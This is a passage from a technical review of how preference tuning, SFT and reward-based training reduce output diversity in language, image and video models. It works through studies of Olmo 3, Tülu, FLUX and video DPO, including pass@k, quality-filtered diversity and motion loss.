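Preference tuning's share of the total loss varies widely between these models. In Olmo 3's Think branch, DPO accounts for 4 of the 62 points lost, or about 6%. In the Instruct branch, it accounts for 23 of 66 points, or 35%. Measured by branching factor, its share in OLMo 2 is between a fifth and a third for the smaller model and about 60% for the larger one, depending on whether each percentage is relative to the base model or to the previous stage.

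The share depends on how much variety SFT has left, so a better measure of preference tuning's effect is the fraction of the remaining variety it removes. Preference tuning removed 37% of the remaining semantic diversity in Olmo 3 Instruct. In the Llama summarisation models trained on human preferences, it removed 30% with ORPO, 48% with DPO and 54% with PPO. In Olmo 3 Think, which SFT had already narrowed severely, it removed 11%. On this evidence, preference tuning removes roughly a third to a half of the semantic variety of a model that still has plenty, and much less from one that doesn't. SFT and preference tuning both contributed to the narrowing in every model here whose developers released the intermediate stages.

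Even these figures don't isolate the effect of human taste. Nearly all the pairs in Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO stage were based on model size or a GPT model's ratings, not human ratings, so human typicality bias can't directly explain most of that stage's narrowing. The algorithm may also contribute. G. and Lindsey cite work by Park and colleagues in which clipping, which limits the size of each update in PPO and GRPO, lowered entropy even when the rewards were random. The clearest cases of narrowing from human judgements are the summarisation experiments by Kirk and colleagues and in the domain-shift study. Both compare an RLHF or DPO model with an SFT model trained on human-written summaries.

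Dividing the narrowing between stages also understates the effect of preference tuning, because much of today's SFT data comes from chatbots that have usually been through preference tuning themselves. When a new model imitates GPT-4's answers, any narrowness it picks up counts as a loss at SFT, even if preference tuning produced it in GPT-4. To measure this inherited narrowness, researchers would need to fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers from before the teacher model's preference tuning, and another copy on the same teacher's answers from after it.

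## How much of the lost variety was errors

A base model's mistakes count towards its diversity score. If it gets a sum wrong in ten different ways, it scores higher on most measures than a model that gets the sum right every time. Some of the narrowing during training must therefore be improvement, but measuring how much requires a rule for which answers are good enough to count.

### Counting only acceptable answers

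Suppose that, before tuning, the dinner model also makes four different inedible suggestions, each with a probability of 10%. In the table below, raw diversity is the chance that two random suggestions differ. Quality-filtered diversity is the same chance when both suggestions are edible. The last column gives the expected number of different edible dishes in ten tries.

| Model | Soup | Risotto | Tacos | Inedible | Raw diversity | Quality-filtered diversity | Edible dishes in ten tries |
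|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| Errors removed | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 2.9 |
| Slightly narrowed too | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| Severely narrowed too | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.7 |

Removing the errors alone lowers raw diversity from 0.82 to 0.62 and leaves quality-filtered diversity unchanged. In the last row, raw diversity has fallen by 0.64 and quality-filtered diversity by 0.44, so about 68% of the fall remains when only edible suggestions are counted.

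The slightly narrowed model's edible suggestions are less varied than the untuned model's, but ten tries produce more different edible dishes because every suggestion is edible. Researchers who measure how much the good answers differ from each other can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model from researchers who count the different good answers.

### The Olmo 3 decomposition

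Karouzos and colleagues studied six tasks where a program could check the answers. For each prompt, they measured the average embedding distance among all 16 answers, then among the correct ones if there were at least two. They report that 83% of the fall in diversity remained when they compared only correct answers on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as format requirements. The share was 57–64% on maths and, for two sets of Python problems, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval.

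The averages in the study's appendix allow a rough check. These are the figures for the base model and the finished Instruct model:

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that persists | Share stated in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| Grade-school maths | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% (all maths) |
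| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Only MBPP differs greatly. In the appendix figures, 38% is the share that disappears when the wrong answers are removed, so the study may have swapped the two parts. A separate measure of how much correct programs differ in structure also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP, where it fell from 0.93 to 0.69. On HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

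The HumanEval result is less reliable than it seems because the base model rarely solved the problems. The study gives its accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. The figure for variety among its correct answers therefore covers only the few problems it solved at least twice, which were probably the easiest, while the tuned model's figure covers nearly all the problems.

In maths, most of the loss of variety remains when only correct answers are compared, but the base model's correct answers varied little to begin with. Their Vendi score on grade-school problems was only 1.7. The tuned models' correct answers scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks.

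These shares cover all of post-training. Errors explain less of the loss from DPO alone, based on the same appendix's figures for the Instruct branch. On algebra, the distance fell from 0.132 to 0.071 among all answers and from 0.110 to 0.067 among correct ones, so about 70% of the fall remained when only correct answers were counted. Accuracy dropped from 56% to 51%. Geometry followed the same pattern, and on MBPP the whole fall remained while accuracy rose by one point. Grade-school maths was the exception, since DPO raised both accuracy and the variety of correct answers. These are small differences in one 7-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that SFT had already removed most of the varied mistakes and that DPO mainly reduced the variety that was left.

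### What the model gained in quality

Stories and summaries can't be marked right or wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues used a GPT model to compare them in pairs. The finished Think and Instruct models each beat the base model in over 97% of story comparisons, although their stories were much less varied.

Preference tuning contributed little to that gain in story quality. The Instruct model won 93% of the comparisons after SFT alone and 97% after DPO. DPO improved news summaries far more. Against the original summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the model won 20% of comparisons after SFT and 95% after DPO. DPO also removed more variety here than on most other tasks, but most users would probably accept that loss because few people need 16 different summaries of one article.

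The judge read one story from each model at a time, so it couldn't penalise a model for telling nearly the same story 16 times. It may also have favoured a familiar style, since the Instruct model's training data included answers from GPT models. A preference for that style can't fully explain the result, because the Think model learned from other companies' models and won just as often. The base model was a weak opponent. Its stories were the most varied in meaning but reused far more of their wording than the tuned models' stories, which would fit long stretches of repetition.

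### Counting different working programs

Shypula and colleagues measured how much usable variety models produce in a fixed number of tries. They wrote 108 programming prompts. Each prompt describes an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and asks for a function that processes it, but doesn't specify what the function should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. The models were base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including the Tülu models, whose developers released separate SFT and DPO checkpoints.

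The preference-tuned models were less diverse than the SFT models on a measure that ignored whether programs worked, and more diverse when only valid programs counted. The SFT models' valid programs still varied more among themselves, but the preference-tuned models produced enough extra valid programs to make up for their duplicates.

It is less clear how much of this reversal comes from preference tuning. In the direct comparison between SFT and DPO, DPO's lead in valid variety was 0.39 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Models that Shypula and colleagues label as trained with reinforcement learning had a much larger lead of 2.49 standard deviations. However, the only such models they could match with SFT versions were from the Tülu 3 family, which went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The code results are therefore better evidence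 that preference tuning doesn't reduce valid variety than that it increases it.

For creative writing, a GPT model scored each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories. Shypula and colleagues multiplied each pair's diversity by the quality of both stories. Their statistical summary puts DPO well ahead of SFT, but the scores they publish for individual models are much closer. These are the averages over three prompt formats for Llama 3.1 8B and its Tülu 3 versions, out of 100:

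| Model | Quality | Raw diversity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |

Going by these scores, DPO reduced variety about as much as it raised quality, and all of the improvement over the base model came from SFT. Tuning doesn't guarantee an improvement, as Meta's own tuned version of the same model had a combined score of only about 4.

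### What the threshold decides

The rule for which outputs count as good enough largely determines which model scores as more varied. In the programming test, any program that ran and returned something counted as valid, even one that returned its input unchanged. A rule this lenient favours the tuned model when the base model often fails it and the tuned model usually passes.

If every output from both models meets the quality threshold, quality-filtered diversity equals raw diversity and the model with the narrower range scores lower, as in Ansari's random-number test. In games such as West and Potts's, variety is part of quality.

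Stricter requirements can widen preference-tuned models' lead over SFT models. Shypula and colleagues repeated the programming test with an added rule that programs must return a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers. The lead grew from 0.77 to 1.04 standard deviations, presumably because preference-tuned models follow such instructions more reliably. In a smaller writing test with ten prompts and a fixed quality cut-off, preference-tuned models led by 0.58, which was borderline statistically significant. DPO's lead on its own was not significant.

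The writing score multiplies diversity by the quality of both stories, so quality counts twice. Raising average quality from 57 to 88 multiplies the quality part of the score by about 2.4, so raw diversity could fall by more than half without lowering the combined score. If quality counted once, the same rise would offset a fall of only about a third.

Filtering by taste can also remove a good story because it is unfamiliar, a risk that doesn't arise when the test is whether a program crashes. If a judge shares human raters' typicality bias, the filter will discard some good unusual stories before anyone measures variety, and their loss will look like the removal of errors.

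### One good answer or many tries

For a user who reads a single answer, pass@1 matters most. A programmer who can run 100 candidate programs through a set of tests cares more about pass@100, since one working program is enough. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on each try, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 60%. With 16 tries per problem, the first model solves practically every problem, while the second still solves 60%.

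Majority voting samples several answers from a model and returns the most common one, so it doesn't require a way to check them. It helps the first model in this example as long as that model's wrong answers are scattered, but it doesn't help the second, which gives the same answer every time. Voting lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 15 samples is right only 21% of the time.

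In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 56% to 80%. Voting raised the finished Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, since all the models solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. The base model already had most of the ability but did not solve problems reliably, and even with voting it scored 13 points below a single try by Think.

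It is fairer to compare models with the same accuracy. With its reasoning switched off, Think solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first try, as did an RL-Zero model trained on maths. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model. Think probably gained less because it kept failing on the same problems. It solved 68% of them at least once in 16 tries, against 79% for the RL-Zero model. Karouzos and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the RL-Zero model's correct answers, which were twice as varied, but voting counts only final results, and these are the same for all correct solutions to such a problem, however different their working.

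Voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Think's accuracy fell from 8.6% to 6.9%, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that collapse amplifies the error when a model's most common answer is wrong. That follows from the arithmetic, but their data don't show that tuning made the problem worse, because the base model lost almost as much (10.0% to 8.6%) and Instruct lost only 0.1 points. Pass@16, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 tries, is a stronger sign of harm. It dropped from 28.5% in the base model to about 19% in both finished models.

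On other tasks, pass@16 rose despite the loss of diversity. The finished Instruct model solved 63% of geometry problems within 16 tries, up from 50% for the base model, and 81% of algebra problems, up from 76%. A narrower model can solve more problems even with repeated sampling. In the Instruct branch, however, DPO itself lowered pass@16 on geometry from 61% to 55%, and later training with verifiable rewards raised it to 63%.

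### The comparison with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a useful comparison for preference tuning because it rewards every correct answer equally. If RLVR narrows the range of correct answers a model gives, the cause can't be a preference for some of them over others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems and tested it with up to 256 tries per problem. On MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, training with the GRPO algorithm gave these results:

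| Tries per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

The trained model did much better with one try but worse with eight or more. The drop was larger on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, a simpler training algorithm lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, from 78.5% to 68.7%.

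Chen and colleagues blame training that continues on problems the model can already solve. Their algorithm samples eight answers per problem. If even one is right, the model's success rate is probably high enough that 256 tries would almost certainly include a right answer. At a success rate of just 1%, the chance of at least one right answer in 256 tries (pass@256) is already 92%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

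They tested this by training only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. With ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it no longer solved a larger number of others, much as Wu and colleagues had found. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set, with no KL penalty, so the balance could differ in other setups.

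Pass@k can also hide narrowing, because a model that is right more often scores higher even if it always gives the same right answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring the chance that two correct answers are different solutions. The test problems, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, have many valid solutions. The program that checks each answer also identifies which solution it is, so rewording an answer doesn't count as variety.

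Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training algorithms and five kinds of problem. In the worst case, the number of Python problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22, out of 128. The measure counted only correct answers, so none of this loss came from removing errors.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All seven had an effective number of correct solutions below 1.5, on problems with up to 355. On 128 of the harder colouring problems, all eight of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to each were correct, but they included only 1.16 different colourings on average. On the Python problems, even 512 tries found between one and four of several hundred possible solutions. The researchers measured these models only after training, so the results can't show whether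 RLVR, preference tuning or something else concentrated them.

This lost variety can matter when circumstances change, though much of it may not otherwise, because one valid colouring is usually as good as another. d'Aliberti and colleagues had models produce eight answers, then removed an option those answers could use, such as a colour or an ingredient. Models were more likely to have a valid alternative ready if their training had also regularly revisited one stored example of each correct solution found so far. On average, revisiting these examples raised both accuracy and variety at all three model sizes tested, so a model trained on verifiable rewards doesn't have to lose its alternative solutions to become more accurate.

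## What reward tuning does to image and video models

In studies of language models, the effects of preference tuning are hard to separate from those of the supervised fine-tuning before it. Most experiments on image models avoid this problem because researchers tune a pretrained model directly against a reward and compare it with the original. The reward usually comes from a model of people's judgements, but some rewards measure something else, such as how steady a video is.

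### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the models in these experiments are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. During training, a program mixes a real image x with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t) x + t ε

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). Flow models use this mixture, while older diffusion models weight the two parts differently. The network receives the noisy image, t and the prompt, and learns to predict what to remove. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often for a few dozen steps, removing a little noise each time.

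Early steps set an image's layout, or the overall motion in a video, and later steps fill in the detail. Many samplers add no randomness after the start, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the image. With these samplers, a narrow model turns very different starting noise into nearly the same image for the same prompt.

### Tuning a diffusion model

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to tune a diffusion model on a reward. One is reinforcement learning, which DDPO applies by treating each denoising step as a decision. Each step in DDPO includes a little randomness, so the program can calculate how probable the step was. A reward model scores the finished image, and training adjusts the probabilities of all the steps that led to it according to the score. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO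 work similarly but score each image relative to others made from the same prompt. These methods need only a number for each image, so the reward can come from any source that can score an image.

DRaFT needs a reward model that is a neural network. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the reward model's score, then works back through the denoising steps to adjust the image model's weights. A variant called DRaFT-1 uses less compute because it works back through only the last step. DRaFT learns from fewer images than DDPO, but it also quickly exploits flaws in the reward model.

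Diffusion-DPO learns from pairs of images, as DPO does from pairs of answers. The exact probability of an image is hard to calculate, so the method uses the denoising error instead. Write e_p for the squared error of the model in training when it removes noise from an image, and e_q for the reference model's error. The loss for a preferred image w and a rejected image l is

−log σ( −β { [e_p(w) − e_q(w)] − [e_p(l) − e_q(l)] } )

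The loss falls as the model gets better at denoising w relative to l, so, as with text, it can fall even when the model gets worse at denoising both images.

### LPIPS and DreamSim distances

Most of this research uses two measures of how much images differ, LPIPS and DreamSim. LPIPS runs a pair of images through a vision network and compares the network's internal responses at each location, so it is sensitive to texture and layout. DreamSim compares embeddings from a model trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. Both give 0 for identical images. Kang and colleagues follow the usual practice of averaging each distance over all pairs in a batch.

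The average distance between pairs of images can hide repetition. Four images have an average distance of 0.5 if every pair is 0.5 apart, but also if three are identical and the fourth is at a distance of 1 from each of them. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness in *It's Never Too Late*. They found that people preferred sets of images chosen with measures of the whole set, such as the Vendi score.

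### How much variety images lose

In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, on 40 simple prompts about animals. The reward was the LAION aesthetic score, a model's estimate of how attractive an image is. They also recorded scores from ImageReward, a separate model of human preference whose score depends partly on whether the image fits the prompt.

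| Method | Aesthetic score (the reward) | Average LPIPS distance | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search, no tuning) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DDPO and DRaFT reduced the average distance between images by more than a quarter. The LPIPS column gives distances between images from all the prompts, so even pictures of different animals became more alike. Many also had the same kind of background. Lee and colleagues took these two rows from the last checkpoint before the images broke down, so results from further training would have looked worse.

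ImageReward, a second measure of human preference, also fell, although it varied a lot between the three runs of each method. Tuning usually makes a language model's answers better as well as more alike, but here the images became more alike and, by this measure, worse. Removing bad images is therefore unlikely to explain much of the lost variety.

DAS doesn't change the model's weights. It searches among partly denoised candidates for ones likely to score well, and it reached the same reward as DRaFT with no loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues got a similar result when they picked the best of 16 summaries, so a high reward doesn't by itself require outputs to be alike. But DAS needs extra computation for every image. DAV, Lee and colleagues' own method, is designed to avoid this by alternating between searching for good images and training the model to imitate them, much like rejection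 sampling. It reached a higher reward than DRaFT, and its loss of variety was about two-thirds as large.

The training algorithm can affect variety even when every method has a KL penalty. Kang and colleagues compared several such methods while limiting how often each could query the aesthetic score. SEIKO, which backpropagates through a learned substitute for the reward, reached a score of 7.80 with an average DreamSim distance of 0.24. Their own method, SQDF, reached 7.87 with a distance of 0.53. SQDF gives early denoising steps less credit for the final score. Removing this discount eventually raised the reward further, but variety and fit to the prompt dropped significantly. The early steps settle the layout, so optimizing them strongly for reward may make the compositions alike.

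### Preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at what the images converge on. They tuned FLUX.1 Dev, a newer open model, with HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human preferences between images. HPS-v2.1 scores how closely an embedding of the image matches an embedding of the prompt.

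The reward model HPS-v2.1 gives higher scores to smooth, glossy images. In one example, a prompt for a minimalist image produced an oily, over-rendered one, which HPS-v2.1 scored high and a person scored low. Tuning on such a reward pushed the image model towards one polished style, often with overexposure, whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse.

They built a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

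- **Identity:** The prompts ask for portraits that differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features. The score is the average similarity between the faces, so lower is more varied.
- **Style:** The prompts name 27 art styles. The program matches each image to the most similar real painting in a large collection, then estimates how much of the collection the model can reach, relative to a set of real paintings.
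- **Layout:** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one type. The score measures how little the objects' positions overlap when the model draws the same prompt several times.
- **Tone:** The prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up the spread of all three across the images.

The table gives the results with HPS-v2.1 as the only reward. D²-Align is Chen and colleagues' own method.

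| Model | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal spread | HPS-v2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
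| DanceGRPO with corrected reward | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.319 |

Tuning FLUX with Flow-GRPO removed three-quarters of its style coverage and more than half of its tonal spread. When 20 people picked the model that best showed the requested range of tones, they chose untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%. SRPO, another reward-based method, mostly avoided this collapse, but its HPS-v2.1 score was lower than the untuned model's, so it had hardly optimised that reward.

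The layout score compares images generated from the same prompt, while the other three scores compare images whose prompts explicitly ask for differences. A model that responds to "muted colors" and "neon colors" with the same bright picture has ignored an instruction, so users can't recover the variety by changing the prompt. Scores on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asked for, also fell from 0.663 to about 0.52 for both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO.

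#### Correcting the reward

Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. D²-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned adjustment. If e is the prompt's embedding inside the reward model and b is the adjustment, the method computes

e₊ = normalise(e + b) and e₋ = normalise(e − b)

and scores the image against e₋ + 1.5(e₊ − e₋) instead of e. It first learns b while the image model is frozen, by raising the adjusted scores of that model's images. It then fixes b and tunes the image model. Because b comes from the untuned model's images, the corrected reward may work partly by favouring images that resemble them.

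D²-Align matched or beat the untuned model on all four kinds of variety. In a separate test on ordinary prompts, evaluators choosing among five models preferred D²-Align's images 48.2% of the time. But D²-Align trained the image model for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Steps of different algorithms aren't equivalent, but the amount of training could explain part of the difference.

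The last row of the table is a cleaner test because only the reward changed. The correction restored DanceGRPO's variety to at least the untuned model's level on all four measures. It also removed most of the gain in the HPS-v2.1 score, which rose by 0.009 instead of 0.051. The lost gain may have been only gloss, but the corrected model also scored close to the untuned model on prompt-following and general appeal. In this test, the correction therefore prevented damage more clearly than it improved the images.

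Adding a second reward also helps. When Chen and colleagues combined HPS-v2.1 with a general measure of how well an image matches its text, Flow-GRPO's style coverage was 0.133 instead of 0.044, though still below the untuned model's 0.179.

### Rewarding variety during training

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used two versions of Stable Diffusion and two rewards based on human preferences. When they tuned version 1.5 with GRPO on one of the rewards, PickScore, the average DreamSim distance between images fell from 0.748 to 0.380. With a KL penalty it fell to 0.415, so the penalty prevented less than a tenth of the drop.

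DRIFT changes training in three ways. It generates twice as many images per prompt as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which leaves out images with unusually high or low rewards. It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding. It also gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group, capped so that strange images don't get too large a bonus. The noise had to be added during training, since adding it only when generating images made no noticeable difference.

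At the same level of reward, DRIFT's diversity was on average 3.9% to 81.4% higher than that of other reinforcement learning methods, depending on the model, the reward and the measure. At the same level of diversity, its reward was 14.4% to 56.5% higher. The 81.4% comes from generalized recall, a measure of coverage on which every tuned model did badly. DRIFT scored 0.17, the other methods scored 0.07 to 0.14, and the untuned model scored 1.

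These percentages compare DRIFT with other tuned models. Its diversity looks lower next to the untuned model's, as these results for version 1.5 with PickScore show:

| Measure | Untuned | GRPO | DRIFT | Share of GRPO's loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.570 | 52% |
| Distance between CLIP embeddings | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.143 | 20% |
| Vendi score | 79.0 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 19% |
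| Generalized recall | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 12% |

DRIFT uses DreamSim for its bonus, and when variety is also measured with DreamSim, it avoided about half of the loss. The other three measures give a better idea of how much variety it preserves, and on those it avoided 12% to 20% of the loss.

Liu and colleagues also present a proof that the bonus doesn't change which model is optimal. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which the total reward for a finished image increases with its distance from the rest of the group. The bonus probably works because it does change the training objective.

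### Choosing different starting noise

Harrington and colleagues left the model unchanged and altered the noise it starts from. Their program draws four samples of noise, generates an image from each, and measures how much the images differ and how good they are. It then works backwards through the model to find small changes to the noise that would improve both measures, and repeats. Another term in the objective keeps the noise at a magnitude the model normally receives.

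With SDXL-Turbo, this raised the average DreamSim distance from 0.262 to 0.457 and the HPSv2 quality score slightly, from 0.284 to 0.292. With Flux.1 schnell, the distance rose from 0.307 to 0.446, but quality fell from 0.304 to 0.293. The Vendi score for SDXL-Turbo reached its maximum of 4 for four images, but the program was optimising a closely related measure, so the DreamSim result is more informative.

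Optimisation mostly changed the noise's low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark that influence composition. A much simpler method is therefore to start from "pink" noise, which has stronger low frequencies. This raised SDXL-Turbo's distance to 0.296 and Flux's to 0.362 without any optimisation.

Some of the missing variety was therefore still in these models, but ordinary random noise rarely produced it. This is only indirect evidence about preference tuning, because the experiment didn't compare the models before and after reward tuning. Both are distilled versions, trained to produce an image in far fewer steps than usual, and their narrowness may have come from distillation or earlier training. The method might not work as well on a model like the one tuned with Flow-GRPO, which had stopped following instructions about style.

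### Why videos lose motion

In video, the clearest loss is movement. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) trace it to how developers collect preferences. Video models are good at slow, nearly static clips, but their fast-moving clips often have distorted limbs or flicker. A rater comparing a clean, still clip with a lively one that shows a deformed arm can reasonably choose the still one.

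If moving clips have more visible faults than still ones, preference data can favour still clips even when no rater cares about motion. Suppose 20% of still clips and 60% of moving clips have visible faults, and raters choose the clean clip when only one is clean and otherwise choose at random. When a still clip is compared with a moving one, the still clip is the only clean one 48% of the time. In another 44% of comparisons, both clips are clean or both are faulty, and the still clip wins half of those, which brings its total to 70%. The preference labels don't record that raters were reacting to faults, so DPO trains the model to avoid motion as well.

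Wu and colleagues tested this with human preferences on five-second clips. They generated two clips for each of 30,000 prompts and had about 10,000 usable pairs left after removing ties. They then measured the strength of motion ("dynamic degree") on 419 prompts about people in action:

| Model | Dynamic degree | Visual quality | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 83.69 | 0.112 | 0.261 |
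| After SFT | 84.93 | 0.105 | 0.273 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.55 | 0.172 | 0.355 |
| DPO on pairs with matched motion | 79.95 | 0.152 | 0.347 |
| DenseDPO | 84.73 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Ordinary DPO improved visual quality and how well the videos matched their text prompts, but it lowered the motion score by about 11 points. SFT had not lowered the score, so the preference stage was responsible. Wu and colleagues point to the same effect in earlier studies of two other video models, CogVideoX and VideoCrafter-v2.

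DenseDPO makes two changes to remove the link between motion and faults. The first is to make both clips in a pair from the same real video, by adding a lot of noise to it and denoising it twice with different random noise. This skips the early denoising steps, which settle the overall motion, so both clips keep the original's movement and differ mainly in detail. Raters then can't favour the stiller clip, because the two move about equally. This change alone recovered about two-thirds of the lost motion, but visual quality and text match were lower than with ordinary DPO, probably because the clips in each pair were too similar for the model to learn much from them.

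The second step gets more information from each pair by having raters judge every one-second segment separately, which is easy because the two clips line up in time. In more than 60% of the pairs, raters preferred each clip in at least one segment, so a single label for the whole clip would also have rewarded the faulty parts of the winner. The model was trained with segment labels on 10,000 pairs, a third as many as raters compared for ordinary DPO. It kept its original motion and matched or beat ordinary DPO on quality.

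AI raters can replace people in labelling video preferences, but only for short segments. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the human choice on about 70% of one-second segments but 53% of whole clips, which is close to chance. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on o3's segment labels, motion stayed close to the pretrained level on a second benchmark. Training on o3's whole-clip labels reduced motion, even though the two clips in each pair were matched for movement.

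### When the reward favours stillness

Automatic rewards can have the same bias without any human rater. Li, Gao and colleagues tested rewards for video-editing models in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (November 2026). An instruction to change a walker's clothes, for example, shouldn't make the person stop walking. From each edited clip, they made three versions with less motion: one that showed every second frame twice, one that showed every fourth frame four times, and one that froze on the first frame.

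The main reward tested was a composite of match to the instruction, preservation of the source video and consistency between neighbouring frames. It gave one of the three reduced versions the highest score in 97% of cases. This is largely because of the consistency term, since a frozen video is perfectly consistent. Without that term, the figure was 62%.

Two reward models trained on human feedback, VideoScore and VideoReward, gave a reduced-motion version the top score in 80% and 76% of cases. Three of the four candidates had reduced motion, so picking at random would give 75%. The models' overall scores were therefore closer to insensitive to motion than biased against it. However, VideoReward's separate score for motion quality was highest for a reduced-motion version 98% of the time.

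People did not have this difficulty. In pairwise comparisons, 25 raters preferred the original to the version with every second frame in 96% of votes, and to the version with every fourth frame in 98%. This fits the DenseDPO result. Raters choose still clips when those clips have fewer faults, but strongly prefer movement when the clips are otherwise the same.

Li and colleagues then used DRaFT-1 to tune two editing models on these rewards. The table shows the change in motion and, in brackets, the change in CLIP-T, a score for how well the video matches the text:

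| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% (+0.05) | +19% (+0.02) |
| VideoScore | −21% (+0.01) | −42% (+0.01) |
| Motion-aware reward | +1% (+0.00) | +9% (+0.02) |

With the composite reward, UniVideo lost 61% of its motion while its text match improved, so a developer watching only the text score would have missed the loss. But in a smaller test on eight source videos, the same reward increased motion in CogVideoX-2b. The effect of a biased reward on motion therefore also depends on the model.

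The 61% result is also more about reward tuning in general than about preferences, because the composite combines automatic measures. The VideoScore row is closer to preference tuning, and motion fell in both of its tests. Choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary outputs, without any training, caused no comparable loss of motion, presumably because none of the outputs was nearly frozen.

The motion-aware reward in the last row takes the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input. Li and colleagues trained it to score original clips above both slowed clips and clips with random jitter. When trained without the jitter examples, it did no better than chance at telling real movement from shaking. In the main test, the finished reward never gave a reduced version the top score.

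Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the two rewards tracked human ratings of quality about equally well on normal edited clips. The rank correlation was 0.55 for the composite and 0.57 for the motion-aware reward. A reward can correlate with human ratings on the videos that models usually make and still fail on the ones that training pushes a model towards.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

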